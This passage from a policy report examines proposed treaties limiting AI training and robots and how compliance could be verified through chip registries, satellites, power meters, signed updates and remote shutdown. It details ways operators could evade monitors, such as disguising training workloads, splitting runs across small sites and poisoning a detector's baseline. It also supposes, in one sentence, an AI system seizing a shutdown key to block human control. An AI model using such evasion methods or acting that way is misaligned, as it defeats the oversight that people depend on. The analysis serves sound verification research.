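| Universal peace treaty | No war, through optional protocols | States and the UN | Sanctions, and force for some breaches | War | Only when states use them in war |

None of these proposals is mainly about robots. Most would affect a robot only through the model that directs it, and a compute threshold is a poor guide to what a robot can do. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of data. A robot model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, so it would need approval under MIRI's plan. A model with 1 billion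 parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would not need approval, even if it controlled a stronger robot. People could also keep existing models under the plan, so manufacturers could install them in any number of new robots.

A treaty on robots could borrow from the national rules that RAND considered. Governments might readily agree to ban armed civilian robots, since few want private robot armies. But an unmodified humanoid can pick up a nail gun, and a ban on built-in weapons would not cover this. A ban on general-purpose AI in robot controllers would have to cover models that control the robot from a data centre as well as those running on the robot itself.

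A limit on fleet size would address the danger of one attacker commanding many robots. For example, a treaty could bar any company from changing the software of more than 50,000 mobile robots (an illustrative number) in one day. Negotiators would have to define many terms in such a clause, including what counts as a mobile robot and what counts as a software change.

A treaty limiting the number of mobile robots that one company can update would have to specify whether driverless cars count, since they cannot handle tools but can carry explosives. It would also have to define "company", because a maker could divide its fleet among ten subsidiaries, and the supplier of the AI model may be able to send updates too. Counting all the robots that accept updates signed with the same digital key, whoever owns them, would be safer. The count would also have to be worldwide. A maker with 40,000 robots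 in China and 40,000 in Europe could be within the limit in each market, but someone who stole its key could send updates to all 80,000. An international rule therefore has an advantage over separate national ones, because an importing country cannot easily find out the total.

The daily limit would also delay urgent security fixes. With a million robots on one key, a hostile update would reach only 5 per cent of them on the first day, but an urgent fix would take 20 days to reach them all. The treaty could exempt urgent fixes, but a hijacker would claim the same exemption. Negotiators could require makers to obtain a second signature from an independent body before using it. Even then, the clause would not stop an attacker who found a flaw that all the robots shared and broke into each one directly.

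## Technical evidence on whether compliance could be checked

Every limit in these proposals, from a ceiling on training to a cap on robot updates, depends on someone checking whether companies and governments comply. For AI, inspectors would need to know who holds large numbers of chips, what runs on them, and whether a finished model meets the agreed limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between false accounts of declared work and work that a developer never declared. Undeclared work might run in a known data centre or at a secret site.

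Inspectors must also avoid learning more than they need to check compliance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets, which for an AI company would include its model weights.

### How many chips a violation takes

MIRI proposes a ceiling on training of 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when running at 40 per cent of its advertised peak. At that rate, one chip would take 79 years to reach the ceiling, and a thousand chips would take about 29 days.

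*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how easily outsiders could find data centres of different sizes. The table shows its estimates alongside the same calculation for 10²⁴ operations and for 10²⁷, which is the limit in two of the proposals the paper compares.

| Chips | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ | Time for 10²⁷ | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 792 years | No, they fit in a 12-metre container |
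| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years | Poorly |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly, unless hidden |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 289 days | Yes, unless very well hidden |

Someone could therefore break the lower limit within a month in a building that satellites would probably miss, but breaking the higher one within a year would take an enormous site. A low limit covers more of the dangerous work but is much harder to police.

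Better algorithms make this worse. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the estimate MIRI uses, 333 chips could train an equally capable model in 29 days next year, and 111 chips could do so the year after, both with fewer than 10²⁴ operations.

A developer could also divide the original run among ten containers with 100 chips each, which could finish it in about a month if they could exchange results quickly enough. An inspector who found one container would see a site that would need 289 days to finish the run by itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the method is improving. Ansari also lists ways to stay below a threshold without hiding anything, such as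 fine-tuning an existing model or training a small one to imitate a larger one.

### Finding the chips

The main methods are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who received each new chip | Older and smuggled chips, and what any chip does | Proposed, but needs no basic research |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips at declared sites | Secret sites and most software | Could start now |
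| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Small or well-hidden sites | In use |
| Power meters at known sites | Signs of training | Some disguised work | Tested on single chips and in simulation |
| Tamper-evident devices on chips | Operations, data and software | Chips without the device | Designs and some components |
| Whistleblower protection | Secrets that staff know | Small or loyal teams | Could start now |

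A registry of advanced chips is practical because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, three companies supply the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and stop production at any factory they couldn't track.

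Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has matched only 15 per cent of them to a particular facility. It looked only for large, visible facilities, so governments could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, a thousand times as many as the example requires.

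A server could help verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from another place.

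Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a hotel. Electricity records have a similar limit, since millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but their work relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

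### What runs on known chips

Inspectors could immediately count the chips in a declared data hall, but the count would not show whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. A power meter may be able to detect training, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall.

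Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside a data centre. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did nothing to hide them. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. Other work with a similar rhythm can cause false positives.

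A sensor closer to the chip does better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software that had learned only what permitted work looks like flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. But the software learns from a recording of permitted work, and an operator who secretly trains a model during that recording can make training look normal. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm was enough to hide one disguised run completely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong.

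Detecting training is easier than measuring how much computation a chip has done. The energy that an operation uses depends on the data and the number format, so an operator can do the declared work using less energy and use the energy saved for something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips and found a way to hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. If the verifier could repeat the declared work under the same conditions, with the tightest of the restrictions they considered, the most an operator could hide fell to 5.9 per cent. If each chip in the example had a full capacity of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an operator could secretly finish the forbidden run in 71 days using 41 per cent of capacity, or in 490 days using 5.9 per cent.

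A developer would save snapshots of a model during training so that a verifier could rerun a few stretches and check that each led from one snapshot to the next. The reruns would need a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The verifier could then add up the chip-hours used. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, and the forbidden run needs about 694,000. If the verifier could account for 90 per cent of the total, the operator would have only 72,000 chip-hours left every 30 days, and the forbidden run would take nearly ten months.

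Another possibility is to limit communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, includes such restrictions. They would become less effective as developers learned to train with less communication. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, to give inspectors raw evidence for checking a developer's claims.

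The most ambitious proposal puts a second processor beside each AI chip, in a sealed case. It would monitor the data going in and out, count operations, and erase its secrets if anyone opened the case. The H100 already counts operations, but its counters are for debugging and an operator may be able to tamper with them. Ansari argues that the seal only has to reveal tampering, as a nuclear inspector's does, because no device will keep out a determined state. This aim is more realistic, though a broken seal doesn't show what the operator did afterwards.

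### What people know and what tests show

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their value depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. If each employee had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent with 200 employees and under 10 per cent with ten. Smaller secret projects are therefore harder to find through whistleblowers, as they are by satellite. Staff on a government project would also need a safe way to contact someone abroad, since their own government might be the violator.

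Informants matter even more when the limits are on research, because some research needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking compliance with such limits, including some for finding covert projects.

To check a finished model, the verifier has to test the model that the developer actually uses, without being able to steal it. Protected hardware could confirm that the tested weights match the ones in service. But the tests are still immature, and Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably.

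### Robots

The experiments on power and current used chips or simulated data centres, so applying these methods to robots is inference that still needs testing.

Inspectors could count robots at the factory and compare the total with the supply of parts. Suppose each humanoid contains 30 motors of a certain type and suppliers sell 3.6 million of these motors in a year, enough for 120,000 robots. If makers register only 100,000 robots, they should be able to account for the other 600,000 motors as spares, stock or parts of other machines. The check would work best for specialised motors with few other buyers. It would not reveal dangerous abilities added later by software.

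Unique identifiers, like those China plans for humanoids, would make unregistered machines easier to spot, but they could not show which AI model was directing a robot.

Signed updates could help inspectors check that a robot is running approved software. The maker attaches a digital signature to each update, and the robot rejects software without a valid one. An inspector could also compare a short fingerprint of the installed software with that of the version a laboratory had tested. Some chips already refuse to start unsigned software, so the basic technology exists. However, a valid signature doesn't guarantee that an update is harmless, and anyone who steals the signing key can sign their own software. Signing also doesn't stop an attacker from jailbreaking an approved model.

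Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving a robot only the processing power its job requires. Inspectors could check this at the factory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 70 gigabytes, so a robot with 16 gigabytes of memory could not hold it. But the robot could easily hold a robot model with 3 billion parameters, and small models are becoming more capable. The robot could also take instructions from a large model in a data centre, unless its maker had blocked outside control.

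Random sampling would ease the concern, raised in the RAND paper, that inspectors could not keep up with so many robots. If 1 per cent of a large fleet ran forbidden software, a sample of 300 robots would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the fleet had 50,000 machines or a million. If only one robot in 2,000 ran it, the same chance would require a sample of about 6,000. Owners would have to let inspectors into their homes or send their robots away for inspection, and a maker with advance warning could restore the approved software before the inspection.

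### The security cost of remote shutdown

Remote shutdown seems the obvious safeguard for both chips and robots. Some designs would stop or slow a chip unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. One would cut the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance if the licence expired. MIRI's draft would let its executive council disable chips when it could not verify compliance.

Whoever controls such a switch can also use it for other purposes. Ansari warns that it would give its holder political leverage that many states would find unacceptable. A switch for robots would extend this danger to physical work. In a crisis, a manufacturer's government could order the company to halt robots in a rival's ports, factories and hospitals. A criminal who stole the key could demand a ransom, and an AI system that obtained it could disable robots that people needed to regain control. The switch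 might also make war more likely, since a government that expected to lose its robots in the first hour would have a reason to attack first.

Both basic shutdown designs are vulnerable to blocked signals. A robot that stops only on command keeps going if an attacker blocks the command. One that stops when its licence expires is safer in that respect, but an attacker can shut it down by blocking renewals, without stealing a key.

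Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger of misuse. If five bodies each held a key with a 5 per cent chance of theft in a year, and any three keys were enough, the chance that a thief could trigger the shutdown would be about 0.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if one such key were enough on its own. This assumes the thefts are independent, and a flaw in software that all five used would undo much of the benefit. Three governments might also take too long to agree while robots were hurting people. An emergency stop that someone beside the robot can reach avoids that delay and gives no foreign government any control.

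Verifying compliance doesn't require a remote shutdown switch. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification methods that also enforce the rules. An agreement could give inspectors access to identifiers, software fingerprints and records of use while leaving each country in charge of shutting down its own robots.

### How long it would take

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure devices for their chips, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. The total is five and a half to eight years. If algorithms kept improving at the rate assumed above, three chips could do the work of the thousand in the example after five and a half years. The trend may not last that long, but a system designed for today's clusters could be out of date by the time it was in place.

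In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. Ansari's April 2026 review still cites an assessment that on-chip methods lacked working prototypes.

Researchers disagree about whether governments should wait. Scher and Thiergart concluded that many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough access could make up for missing technology. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is also hopeful and expects new tools to make rules credible without exposing secrets. Ansari is more doubtful because the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that suspicion of cheating alone could undermine monitoring. States might then have to switch off their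 chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would make restraint far more expensive.

This disagreement depends largely on what the first agreement would forbid. Present methods could probably support a registry of new chips, inspections of large data centres and a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations, because breaking that ban within a year would take tens of thousands of chips. They could not reliably enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations while a million chips remained unaccounted for. To enforce that lower limit, governments would first have to gather most of the world's AI chips into monitored sites, as MIRI proposes. Powering off all the chips would then be easier to verify than a rule that allowed some uses, because chips serving customers may also be used for training.
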